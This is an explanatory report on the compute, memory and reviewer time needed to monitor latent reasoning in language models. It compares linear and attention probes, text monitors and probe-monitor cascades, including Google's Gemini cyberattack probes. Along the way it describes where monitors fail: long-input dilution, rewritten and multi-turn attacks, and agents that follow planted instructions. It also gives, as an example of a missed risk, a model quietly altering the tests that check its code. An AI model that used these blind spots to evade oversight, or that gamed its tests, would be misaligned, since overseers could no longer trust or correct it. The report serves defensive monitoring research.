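# The compute and analyst time needed to interpret latent reasoning in deployed AI models

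## What has to be read, and how its cost is counted

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by computing a probability for every word that could come next, picking one, and repeating. On hard problems, many current models produce long intermediate work before the answer. The people responsible for a deployed model have good reason to check that work, since a mistaken assumption or a plan to cheat can appear there first. They can read the work when it is ordinary text, but some models now do part of it in internal numbers that never become text. Interpreting those numbers takes computing power or the time of trained people, and usually both.

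Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then rewrites this vector in turn, and each layer can also use attention to pull in information from earlier tokens. The vector at one token position after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and one trip through the whole stack is a forward pass. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, today's largest models probably have around 100 layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final activation by an output matrix to score every token in its vocabulary, then uses those scores to pick the next token.

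### Why people can read text and not activations

A model with 100 layers can do 100 processing steps in a row. To do more, it writes out an intermediate result and runs the layers again with that text as input. This text is called the chain-of-thought. Developers adopted it because it made models more capable, as Astral Codex Ten recounts. It also happened to help with safety, because the text is mostly in English and people can read it. But thousands of AI systems write millions of pages, more than people can read, so text monitors do most of the reading. These are separate language models that judge another model's reasoning and outputs. The text is also an imperfect record of how a model reasons. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that a model's written reasoning may differ from the reasoning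 that produced its answer.

Latent reasoning is intermediate computation that stays in a model's activations. Every language model does some of it within each forward pass, and the designs below do more of it between one written word and the next. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares how much information a token and an activation can hold. A token carries about 15 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of some 33,000. An activation of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much, though a model may use only a small part of that storage. The bigger problem is that the numbers in an activation, unlike words, have no agreed meaning, and the number in a given position can mean something different in a newly trained model.

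### Two designs, traced by hand

At the end of a pass, a continuous-thought model feeds its final activation straight back in as the next input, in place of the usual vector for a chosen token. Hao and colleagues built such a model, Coconut, on GPT-2, a small, old language model. A marker after the question switches Coconut into latent mode, where its inputs are the activations h₁, h₂ and so on, each the output of the previous pass. A second marker switches it back.

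One test puzzle used by Hao and colleagues concerns a character named Alex and a set of linked, made-up categories. Four of these are one step from Alex: lempus, sterpus, zhorpus and grimpus. The model reads the question and produces a vector, h₁, then takes in h₁ and produces h₂. To find out what these vectors held, Hao and colleagues ended latent mode early and made the model continue in words. After one latent step, the most likely first category was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on the path through grimpus. A model writing out its most likely word at every step would have committed to lempus. Hao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a search that keeps several branches open at once. That is plausible, but the probabilities show only what the model would have written if stopped at that moment, not the full contents of h₁.

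A recurrent-depth model, or looped transformer, keeps writing words but does more before each one, by running the same block of layers several times. Astral Codex Ten gives a four-layer example in which the middle two layers run three times. The path for a single token is

1 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 2 → 3 → 4.

Layer 1 turns the token's vector into the first activation. Layers 2 and 3 produce the second and third, and the third goes back into layer 2 to produce the fourth. After three passes through layers 2 and 3, layer 4 takes the seventh activation and produces the eighth. The output matrix picks a word only after this last step. The model therefore has an effective depth of eight, although it has only four layers of weights.

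Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn-3.5B from scratch in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. The model has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after, so 32 loops turn its eight layers into 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132. Unlike in the toy version, the looped state starts as random numbers, and the block receives the embedded prompt again on every loop, which keeps the repetition stable. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may loop layers too, but Raschka (2026) lists its architecture under rumours in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

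### Counting the states

Let T be the reasoning length, the number of token positions a model uses on a task, whether it fills them with words or with latent steps. An ordinary model then produces

T × (number of layers)

activations. For a recurrent-depth model with loop count R the figure is

T × (unrepeated layers + R × repeated layers).

Over 1,000 positions, the four-layer model produces 4,000 activations if each layer runs once, and 1,000 × (2 + 3 × 2) = 8,000 if two of the layers run three times. The same count works for a continuous-thought model, because each latent step adds one position. Six latent steps in a twelve-layer model produce 72 activations. Huginn at 32 loops produces 132,000 activations over 1,000 positions. Each activation holds 5,280 numbers, so at two bytes per number, the full record of one fairly short answer takes about 1.4 gigabytes. A single pass through the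 same eight layers would produce 84 megabytes.

These counts are upper limits, because a monitor can read one layer and ignore the rest, as monitors that use little compute do. Looping makes it harder to choose what to read. There is one activation per token after layer 3 in an ordinary model, but there are three in the toy looped model, and a detector fitted to the activation from the first pass may not work on the one from the third.

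A larger R can also allow a smaller T. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) proves that a looped transformer can simulate a general-purpose computer while folding R consecutive steps into each token, which shortens the written trace by a factor of R. For example, 1,200 written steps with no looping and 300 tokens with four loops each both run the repeated layers 1,200 times and produce the same number of activations, but the looped version gives a text monitor only a quarter as much text. The proof covers a purpose-built construction whose memory has been filled correctly in advance. Zhou and Lu conjecture, without experimental evidence, that real language models also have a gap between visible length and actual computation.

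### What a forward pass costs

The standard unit of compute is the floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition. A model's parameters are the adjustable weights in its layers. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition (*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, 2026). A text monitor with 4 billion parameters therefore performs about 8 billion operations for every token it reads.

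The rule of two operations per parameter per token needs adjusting in some situations that matter for reasoning models. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a fraction of their weights, so only those weights count. In a recurrent-depth model, a weight used in R loops counts R times. Huginn has about 1.5 billion parameters outside the loop and 1.5 billion inside, excluding embeddings, so 32 loops take 2 × (1.5 + 32 × 1.5) billion, or 99 billion operations per token. An ordinary model would need about 50 billion parameters to use as much compute, the same equivalence Geiping and colleagues give.

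Attention is the remaining correction, because its cost grows with the amount of text already in view. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the whole pass as

2N + 2 × layers × context length × activation length,

with N the number of parameters, and drops the second term because its models had short contexts. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) keeps the term and counts it at twice the rate. On that count, in a model with standard layer proportions, attention costs as much as all the weights once the context reaches six times the activation length. With activations of 5,120 numbers this happens at about 31,000 tokens (61,000 on the older formula). A long reasoning trace can pass either mark, and beyond it the plain rule understates the bill by more than half.

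### Fixed and marginal, machine and human

Operations are one part of the resources a monitor uses. Some of the work is fixed, done once per model or target behaviour, and the rest is marginal, repeated for every further token or transcript. For a linear probe, a small classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries, nearly all the work is fixed. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) attributes the largest share to generating example outputs from the monitored model, which is done once per model and dataset, and only a minor share to fitting the probe afterwards. Storage takes about four bytes per number. Saving one Huginn-sized activation for each of ten thousand examples takes 211 megabytes, and saving all 132 activations at that position would take 28 gigabytes.

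The extra compute a probe needs depends heavily on whether the model has already computed the activations. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, count only the probe's own arithmetic when it reads activations that the model computed anyway while answering. If an operator has to replay the text through a model to get activations, the probe requires a further forward pass and loses most of its compute advantage. Interrupting a model to make it state its current answer, much as Hao and colleagues did with the Alex puzzle, takes more compute than it seems to. The early-stopping paper does this repeatedly along written chains of thought, with at most 24 answer tokens each time, and the interruptions add between 43 and 83 percent to the compute of the original trace.

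Memory and delay behave differently from operations. Each extra loop runs the shared block again and cannot start until the previous loop has finished. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a standard implementation also stores attention data separately for each loop, so this memory grows with the number of loops times the number of layers. Continuous thoughts are sequential as well, which makes old transcripts harder to audit. An auditor who has the text of an ordinary model's reasoning can recompute the activations at every position in parallel, in one pass, but latent steps leave no text to feed in. Hao and colleagues needed n + 1 passes for n latent thoughts in training, and an auditor who did not save the vectors at the time must also run these passes one after another.

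The count also includes analyst hours, the time trained people spend interpreting a model's internals or reviewing alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, lists review burden among the drawbacks of monitoring, along with latency, memory use and the loss from mistaken interventions, but does not measure it. The paper does show that this burden can grow quickly, because people review whole tasks while monitors often raise alarms on single steps. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a harmless task contains n independent checks, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.95ⁿ: 40 percent for ten checks and 64 percent for twenty. If a review takes five minutes, ten thousand harmless tasks take about 42 hours to review with one check each and 334 hours with ten. An operator can avoid this growth by setting the threshold on whole tasks, though a higher threshold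 misses more harmful ones. Gao calculates that certifying a 5 percent false-alarm rate with 95 percent confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks.

### Detection and explanation

Suppose an analyst wants to check the looped four-layer model on one prompt. She could use detection, which means choosing a property in advance, collecting labelled examples of it, and getting back a score. For example, she could train a probe on the seventh activation to estimate whether the user is asking for malware. Or she could look for an explanation of a particular computation, which doesn't require knowing beforehand what the explanation will contain. She might ask what each of the three loops contributed to the output word, and whether altering the second loop's result would change that word.

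*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing to a diagnostic for what information a simple linear classifier can extract from a frozen model. A high score shows that the information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model used it, and Gao is explicit that good probe performance does not imply hidden intent. Gao also argues that if an activation is a fixed function of the model's inputs, an observer with those inputs and unlimited computing power learns nothing more from seeing it. On this view, a probe is useful because it reduces the computation needed to obtain the information.

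A probe can also rank cases well but fail to detect unsafe ones. In one of Gao's tests, on agents facing planted malicious instructions, a probe ranked a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92 percent of the time. At the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5 percent, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

The two products differ in what they miss as well as in the compute and analyst time they need. A malware probe can run on every token, but it has no output for a kind of misconduct that nobody thought to label. An explanation might reveal such misconduct, but it covers only one prompt, and an analyst has to judge whether it is right. The reading of the Alex puzzle falls between the two, because "rorpus, 0.87" needed no labelled examples but doesn't show how the model got there.

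## Linear probes on open models: what one more check costs per token

A linear probe is about the cheapest detector an operator can attach to a model. If an activation h has H entries, the probe's score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_H h_H + b,

where the weights w and the constant b come from training. A high score means that the activation resembles those from the positive training examples. Scoring one token takes H multiplications and about H additions, so 2H operations. Anyone who can download a model's weights can save its activations and fit such a probe, which makes open models a natural place to measure the cost.

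### A probe for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B, an open Meta model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, in which the model's words or actions could have serious real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice would count.

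The researchers first needed labelled examples. When they prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages, particular words were enough to tell the two apart. So they had GPT-4o generate pairs of situations on the same topic with the same kinds of people, then write messages for each situation in four languages and a range of tones and lengths. They also used GPT-4o to rate the stakes from 1 to 10, and discarded messages with ratings between 4 and 7 or with uncertain ratings. About 8,000 examples remained, or roughly 550,000 words.

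They next chose a layer by repeatedly training a simple probe on four fifths of the data and testing it on the remaining fifth. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then fell slowly, and they settled on layer 31. On a looped model, they would also have had to choose a loop. Training then adjusted the probe's weights, over as many as 200 passes through the data, until the high-stakes examples mostly scored above the low-stakes ones.

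This gives a score for every token, but an operator wants one verdict per conversation, so the scores need pooling. Suppose five tokens score 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.8, their maximum is 4, and the last token's score is 0. A rolling probe averages the scores inside a sliding window and keeps the highest average, which is 2 for a window of two tokens. An attention probe uses a second set of weights to determine how much each token counts towards the total. McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe did best on their development data, with simple averaging close behind, and the last-token version did consistently badly. Their explanation is that the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation. In a long reasoning trace, though, averaging can hide a high score, since a single 4 among 10,000 zeros raises the mean by only 0.0004. Long inputs were a problem for Google's Gemini probes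 too.

The last step is choosing a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more real cases but also produces more false alarms. To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

### Accuracy against text monitors

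McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on about 6,500 inputs from six outside datasets, including medical notes, tool-use dialogues and hostile prompts. They compared the probes with text monitors of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used some of these monitors with only a prompt and fine-tuned others on the same synthetic examples.

The attention probe's average AUROC was 0.916, higher than all the 1-billion-parameter monitors and within the range of the 8- to 12-billion-parameter ones. The best text monitor was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to judge the conversation. The paper gives two different averages for it, 0.929 and 0.970, without explaining the difference, so the probe trails by either 0.013 or 0.054. The probe also did worse than nearly every text monitor on the mental-health dataset, and the researchers say they don't know why.

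AUROC makes both kinds of detector look better than they are. At a threshold where 1 percent of low-stakes cases raise an alarm, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55 percent. The test sets were also half high-stakes, whereas a rare kind of misconduct would make up far less of real traffic. Suppose a detector with the probe's error rates screens 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain the target behavior. It flags 43 of the 100 and also 999 harmless ones, so about 4 percent of the alarms are real. With the text monitor's error rates, the figure is 5 percent. Neither could reasonably be used on its own to block users. McKenzie and colleagues recommend the probe as the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only triggers a second check.

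In some hand-written tests, the probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it once the researchers removed the word "emergency". The probe could also miss harmful requests, such as one that called money laundering "responsible" or one that asked for help with harassing people after asking for a Barcelona itinerary.

Guan and colleagues found a similar gap on a different task, detecting harmful responses from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 on complete responses, while Qwen3Guard, a text monitor with 4 billion parameters, reached 0.996. The comparison was closer when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the response was still being written. A rolling probe caught 91 percent of harmful responses and raised false alarms on 1.7 percent of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard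 caught 95 percent and raised false alarms on 5.8 percent. But Qwen3Guard raised its alarms much earlier, at a median of 3 percent of the way through the response, compared with 14 percent for the probe.

### Where the factor of a million comes from

McKenzie and colleagues claim that probes save six orders of magnitude in compute. The figure follows from two formulas that Guan and colleagues give. For L tokens, a rolling probe takes 2LH operations to score them and about 2L more to pool the scores. A text monitor with P parameters has to run a full forward pass, which takes about 2PL. The ratio is

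2PL / (2LH + 2L) = P / (H + 1) ≈ P / H.

Take a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, a monitored model with activations of 8,192 numbers, and a text monitor with 8 billion parameters:

- probe: 2 × 10,000 × 8,192 ≈ 164 million operations
- text monitor: 2 × 8 billion × 10,000 = 160 trillion operations
- ratio: 8 billion / 8,192 ≈ 977,000

The figure of "a million" is roughly right for an 8-billion-parameter monitor, but the ratio is about 122,000 for a monitor with 1 billion parameters and about 8.5 million for one with 70 billion. The type of probe matters less. An attention probe computes two weighted sums per token, which Guan and colleagues count as 4LH operations and McKenzie and colleagues as 2LH, and the higher count halves the saving.

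The formulas also agree with Guan and colleagues' estimates for their test conversations, which averaged a little over 400 tokens. The rolling probe needed 4.53 million operations per conversation and Qwen3Guard needed 3.42 trillion, about 755,000 times as many. P/H gives a ratio of 781,000, and most of the difference comes from the monitors' slightly different token counts.

L cancels, so longer reasoning barely changes the ratio. It rises slightly in the probe's favour because a text monitor's attention computation grows with the square of the length. McKenzie and colleagues leave out that term because none of their inputs exceeded 4,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, including it adds 26 trillion operations to the text monitor's 160 trillion and raises the ratio to about 1.14 million.

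But a ratio this large can make the text monitor sound unaffordable. A 70-billion-parameter model spends about 1,400 trillion operations on the same 10,000 tokens, so the text monitor adds 11 percent to the bill and the probe adds about a hundred-thousandth of one percent. Plenty of operators could pay 11 percent for a single check. The probe's advantage is clearest when they want many checks: twenty separate text monitors would cost more than twice as much compute as the model they watch, and twenty probes would still cost almost nothing. (An operator could ask one text monitor about several problems at once, which narrows the gap.)

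The compute saving disappears if the operator has only the text and must replay it to get activations. Replaying those 10,000 tokens through all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B takes the full 1,400 trillion operations, almost nine times as many as the 8-billion-parameter text monitor uses. Stopping the replay at layer 31, where the probe is applied, still takes about 540 trillion, more than three times as many as the text monitor. The probe itself adds a negligible 164 million.

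Guan and colleagues used their Qwen2.5-32B probes to check smaller models by feeding the smaller models' conversations through the 32-billion-parameter model, which can't be done with latent steps. Each token took about eight times as much compute as it would with Qwen3Guard. The rolling probe's AUROC fell from 0.971 on the 32-billion-parameter model's own responses to 0.962 on those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.887 on those of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model.

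### Measured overhead

Operation counts leave out the time spent copying activations and starting extra calculations on the chip, so measurements on running systems are a useful check. Gao timed the capture step, which copies one layer's activations out of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model during its forward pass, but not the probe's own arithmetic. With one request at a time, a pass took about 26 milliseconds and any slowdown was too small to measure. With eight requests at once, the slowdown was 0.067 percent. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 megabytes, depending on input length.

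In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) measured the overhead of both capturing activations and running classifiers, with up to 1,000 classifiers running at once. Each classifier is a short logical rule, rather than a linear probe, over a few features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero and many of which can be described in words. For example, a spam rule might raise an alarm if a feature for special offers was active anywhere in the message and a feature for personal names was inactive at the end. The average rule in their main configuration used 3.8 features.

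The classifiers ran alongside Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, on a single A100 graphics processor. With 1,000 classifiers using all 42 layers and every token, the model kept 97 to 98 percent of its normal throughput, the number of tokens it handles per second. With ordinary linear classifiers, served by the same efficient method, it kept 95 to 96 percent. Small neural networks and full sparse autoencoders with the same access to layers and tokens cut throughput to between 66 and 81 percent of normal. When every classifier used only one layer and the last token, no type reduced throughput much.

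Each GateWatch classifier needs about 27,000 operations per token, so a thousand need 27 million, or 0.15 percent of the 18 billion that the model itself performs. The measured loss was higher than this count suggests, at 2 to 3 percent. Moving data probably accounts for much of the difference. The loss per classifier is still only 0.002 to 0.003 percent.

These figures measure the resources needed to serve classifiers. They are weak evidence of how well a thousand classifiers would work, because some of the 1,000 GateWatch classifiers were synthetic and many of the rival classifiers had random weights. On 24 real tasks, such as spotting spam or clickbait, the GateWatch rules averaged 80.5 percent accuracy, against 83.8 percent for the best probes on raw activations. Those probes used only layer 20 at the last token, while GateWatch could use every layer and token.

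### Labels, retraining and false alarms

A thousand useful detectors would need a thousand sets of labelled examples, so labelling would limit their number long before processing power did. McKenzie and colleagues gave most of their labelling to GPT-4o. Generating the synthetic data took about three hours, and labelling each outside dataset took a few minutes. People checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed with them. A probe trained this way may still learn to reproduce GPT-4o's labelling of high stakes, including its mistakes, and the tests can't reveal this because GPT-4o labelled the test data too.

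Fitting a probe took up to two hours on one A100 with the activations already stored. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter text monitor took about as long on a faster chip, so probes save little at this stage. The whole project, including failed experiments, cost about $7,000 in computing.

Each new model needs a new probe because its activations differ, though the labels can be reused. McKenzie and colleagues chose a layer and trained a new probe for each of two more models, reaching an AUROC of 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B. At one and a half tokens per word, passing their 550,000 words through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as producing eighty traces of 10,000 tokens, which is trivial for a company serving millions of conversations.

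Probes also need new labels for new settings. Adding only 32 examples from the kind of conversation the probe would monitor improved it noticeably, and adding more made it outperform the prompted 70-billion-parameter monitor. That comparison favours the probe, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune any text monitors on the same examples.

Review time is harder to plan, because the false-alarm rate in use may be far from the one the operator chose. Gao tested this by setting thresholds on one group of harmless cases and measuring false alarms on another. To leave a safety margin, Gao sets the threshold higher than the chosen limit seems to require. With 100 harmless cases and a limit of 10 percent, for instance, the threshold is the fifth-highest score rather than the tenth-highest. If the new cases resemble the old ones, this keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit with 95 percent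 confidence. The table shows Gao's results for probes on activations alone.

| What the probe had to detect | False alarms, 5% budget | Real cases caught | False alarms, 10% budget | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs (data from McKenzie and colleagues) | 1.0% | 50% | 2.0% | 65% |
| A coming refusal | 1.8% | 72% | 8.7% | 78% |
| An agent about to obey planted instructions | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
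| A web-browsing agent about to fail | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

Most of the false-alarm rates came in under budget, but that caution also means more missed cases. For the agents facing planted instructions, the false-alarm rate was 18.7 percent, or 14 alarms in 75 cases, against a budget of 10 percent. If the test cases had come from the same population as the calibration cases, the chance of so many alarms would have been about 0.2 percent. The tasks in the two groups must have differed in some way that affected the scores, and an operator would find this out only after the alarms came in. In the web-browsing test, Gao set no threshold because even a 10 percent budget requires 29 independent harmless cases, and there were only 23.

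Guan and colleagues calibrated their rolling probe on 51 safe responses with no such margin, and it exceeded its false-alarm budget by more. Its false-alarm rate was 6.8 percent on a 1 percent budget and 12.2 percent on a 5 percent budget. Qwen3Guard, with its threshold set on the same responses, had rates of 2.1 and 5.6 percent. For 10,000 harmless responses, reviewing the probe's false alarms would take 102 hours at the 12.2 percent rate, instead of the 42 hours expected at 5 percent. The reviewers' wages could then easily exceed what the operator saved by not running a text monitor.

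### What a probe can't find

Latent reasoning produces no text to monitor, which makes probes attractive. Guan and colleagues tested monitors in a setting close to this situation. Using 1,250 responses from a small reasoning model, they measured how well each monitor predicted, before the answer appeared, whether it would be harmful. Text monitors given only the user's prompt did no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51. The rolling probe, which used activations from the chain-of-thought, reached 0.70, but at its chosen threshold it caught only a quarter of the harmful responses.

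When the text monitors could also read the chain-of-thought, they scored 0.67 and 0.65, slightly below the probe. But they were better than the probe at telling harmful from safe responses to the same prompt, which is the harder test. The probe's activations came from Qwen2.5-32B processing the small model's written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning that had never become text would be easier or harder to classify.

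A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. One trained on high-stakes conversations would give a high score to a frightened patient's question about chest pain, but might give a low score to a model quietly altering the tests meant to check its code. McKenzie and colleagues call this a serious practical problem because any risk nobody anticipates can go undetected.

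## Gemini's production probes: long inputs and staged checking

Google's Gemini models accept prompts of up to about a million tokens, but no input in McKenzie and colleagues' tests exceeded 4,000. János Kramár, Joshua Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* what happens to a probe when the input gets that long. Their findings informed the probes Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks.

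The paper's probes read a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the model processes the user's prompt. They don't monitor the response. Cyberattacks are hard to detect because a request to break into a system can look much like a request to defend one, and both look a bit like ordinary coding.

### Why length breaks a probe

Averaging a probe's scores can hide one high score in a long input. Suppose one suspicious token scores 10, the rest score about 0, and the alarm goes off at an average of 0.05. A 100-token prompt averages 0.1 and sets off the alarm, but a 100,000-token prompt averages 0.0001 and doesn't. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the longer prompt wouldn't help, because ordinary variation in the harmless scores would change the average by much more than the suspicious token does.

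Taking the maximum keeps the signal, which is 10 at either length. But false alarms now build up with every token, as they do with repeated checks on one task. Say the alarm goes off above 8, and one harmless token in 100,000 passes 8 by accident. If tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless prompt is

- 100 tokens: 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1 percent
- 100,000 tokens: 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

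Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still rise with input length. Getting back to 0.1 percent requires a threshold that only one harmless token in 100 million exceeds. That threshold may well be above 10, and the suspicious token would then go undetected.

An attention probe learns which tokens should count, but a long input can still dilute the weight it gives them. It computes each token's weight by raising e to the power of the token's attention score and dividing by the total for all tokens. If a suspicious token's score is 6 higher than every other token's, it gets e⁶ ≈ 403 times the weight of any one of them. Among 100 tokens, that is 403 / (403 + 99), or 80 percent of the total weight. Among 100,000 tokens, it is 0.4 percent. A probe trained on short prompts can therefore learn a gap in scores that is large enough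 for those prompts but far too small for long ones.

*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some evidence of the same effect in another task, detecting false statements in long answers. On one open model, Mistral-Nemo, taking the maximum beat averaging by 0.081 in AUROC when answers were limited to 256 tokens and by 0.121 when the limit was 1,024. The prompts and the mix of true and false answers also changed between the two settings, so length may not be the whole explanation.

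### Probes that score short passages

Kramár and colleagues wanted to train a probe on short prompts and use it on long ones. Their training set had only about 3,200 examples. Security experts picked out the short attack prompts, and most of the harmless ones came from ordinary use of Gemini. For testing, they deliberately used different material, such as coding requests from another Google product.

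The researchers made long test prompts by having Gemini recall public code repositories related to a request, then packing that code around the request until the prompt was near the maximum length. The harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. This is a nearly pure test of dilution, meaning how well a probe detects a harmful request surrounded by a large amount of other text. A long reasoning trace may be quite different, with relevant evidence scattered throughout.

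All the new probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, then score the result with several sets of weights, or heads. MultiMax takes the highest score that any token gets from each head and adds these maxima. The rolling attention probe, which the researchers selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average inside a sliding window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, a single token scoring 10 among zeros produces a window average of 1, while ten consecutive tokens scoring 4 produce an average of 4. Within each window, a token shares the attention weight with only nine others, however long the prompt is.

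A third design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. It started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs, finding MultiMax independently during the search. Its feedback included some long prompts, which partly explains the resulting design's success on long inputs.

The table gives the error rates. The researchers set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

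| Detector | False alarms: short coding prompts | False alarms: long harmless prompts | Missed: short attacks | Missed: long attacks | Missed: multi-turn attacks | Missed: rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
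| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as text monitor | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The averaged linear probe missed nearly every long attack. MultiMax caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 7.8 percent of long harmless prompts, and a version with twenty heads raised them on 82 percent. The paper describes the attention probe's weakness on long inputs as raising too many alarms, but in its own results the probe raised no false alarms and missed 88 percent of attacks.

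The rolling probe largely fixes the length problem, but it does much less well on multi-turn and rewritten attacks, missing about twice as many of each as the text monitor. Multi-turn attacks start innocently and become explicit over several messages, and the training data contained only 41 of them. The rewritten attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had turned into stories. The probe did better than the monitor on already published jailbreaks (prompting tricks meant to get round a model's safeguards), missing 2.4 percent compared with the monitor's 8.7 percent.

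Whether the probes or the language models do better overall depends on how much weight an operator gives to missed attacks. The paper claims that one variant of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but on the paper's main combined measure that variant has an error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe has an error of 2.64 percent. If missed attacks get a fifth of the weight, the selected probe has a lower error than Flash, at 0.88 percent against 1.32 percent.

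### What training on long prompts would cost

The other solution is to train on long prompts, which the table shows works, but storing their activations takes a lot of memory. If each activation were as long as Llama-3.3-70B's, at 8,192 numbers of two bytes each, one layer's activations for a single million-token prompt would fill 16 gigabytes. The entire training set of short prompts, at a guess of 1,000 tokens per prompt, would fill about 52 gigabytes, roughly as much as three long prompts.

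Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long training set into the memory of their chips, even on large clusters, and had to keep swapping data in and out. They wrote a custom loading system that used the hardware about five times more efficiently, and they report that training took 22 times as much compute as it did on short prompts. That might be tolerable for a single probe. If the short run took two hours on one chip, the upper end of what McKenzie and colleagues needed, the long run would take 44 hours. But Kramár and colleagues trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the best, and AlphaEvolve tried thousands of designs, so a 22-fold increase is prohibitive for many teams.

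Running the finished probe on a long input is still cheap. An attention probe looks as though it should have to reweigh all the earlier tokens each time a new one arrives, but it only needs a running average A and a running total of the weights for each head. When a token with score v arrives, the update is

A ← A + β(v − A),

where β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. The probe can then discard the activation. Computation grows in proportion to length and memory doesn't grow at all, which would matter for a monitor following a very long chain of reasoning. The rolling version also has to remember the last ten tokens' scores.

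### Which cases go to the text monitor

A cascade lets the operator use the text monitor's better judgement without paying for it on every prompt. In Google's version the probe has two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through at once if its score is below the lower one and flags it at once if its score is above the upper one. A text monitor reads the prompts in between and decides. The expected cost per prompt is

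probe cost + escalation rate × monitor cost,

where the escalation rate is the share of prompts that go to the monitor.

For the 10,000-token trace discussed earlier, an escalation rate of 8 percent cuts the 8-billion-parameter text monitor's average compute from 160 trillion operations to 12.8 trillion, and the probe adds almost nothing. The probe could be much more elaborate. One that did a thousand times as much arithmetic would add only 0.16 trillion operations, and cutting the escalation rate by a tenth of a percentage point would offset that.

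The formula assumes that long and short inputs are equally likely to go to the monitor, but the results above suggest they may not be. In a hypothetical set of 100 conversations, 95 have 1,000 tokens each and five have 100,000 each. If the probe escalates 3 percent of the short ones and half of the long ones, only about 5 percent of conversations reach the monitor, but they contain 42 percent of all the tokens, so an operator who budgeted for 5 percent would have budgeted far too little.

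Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower combined error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts escalated to Flash as 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. Flash is the better detector, but using it less often can reduce error when it and the probe make different mistakes. Suppose Flash alone would miss nine of 100 attacks. The probe scores four of those nine high enough for the system to flag them without running Flash, but it wrongly clears one attack that Flash would have caught. The cascade then misses 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. Past a certain point, escalating more prompts increases the error because Flash's wrong answers replace correct ones from the probe.

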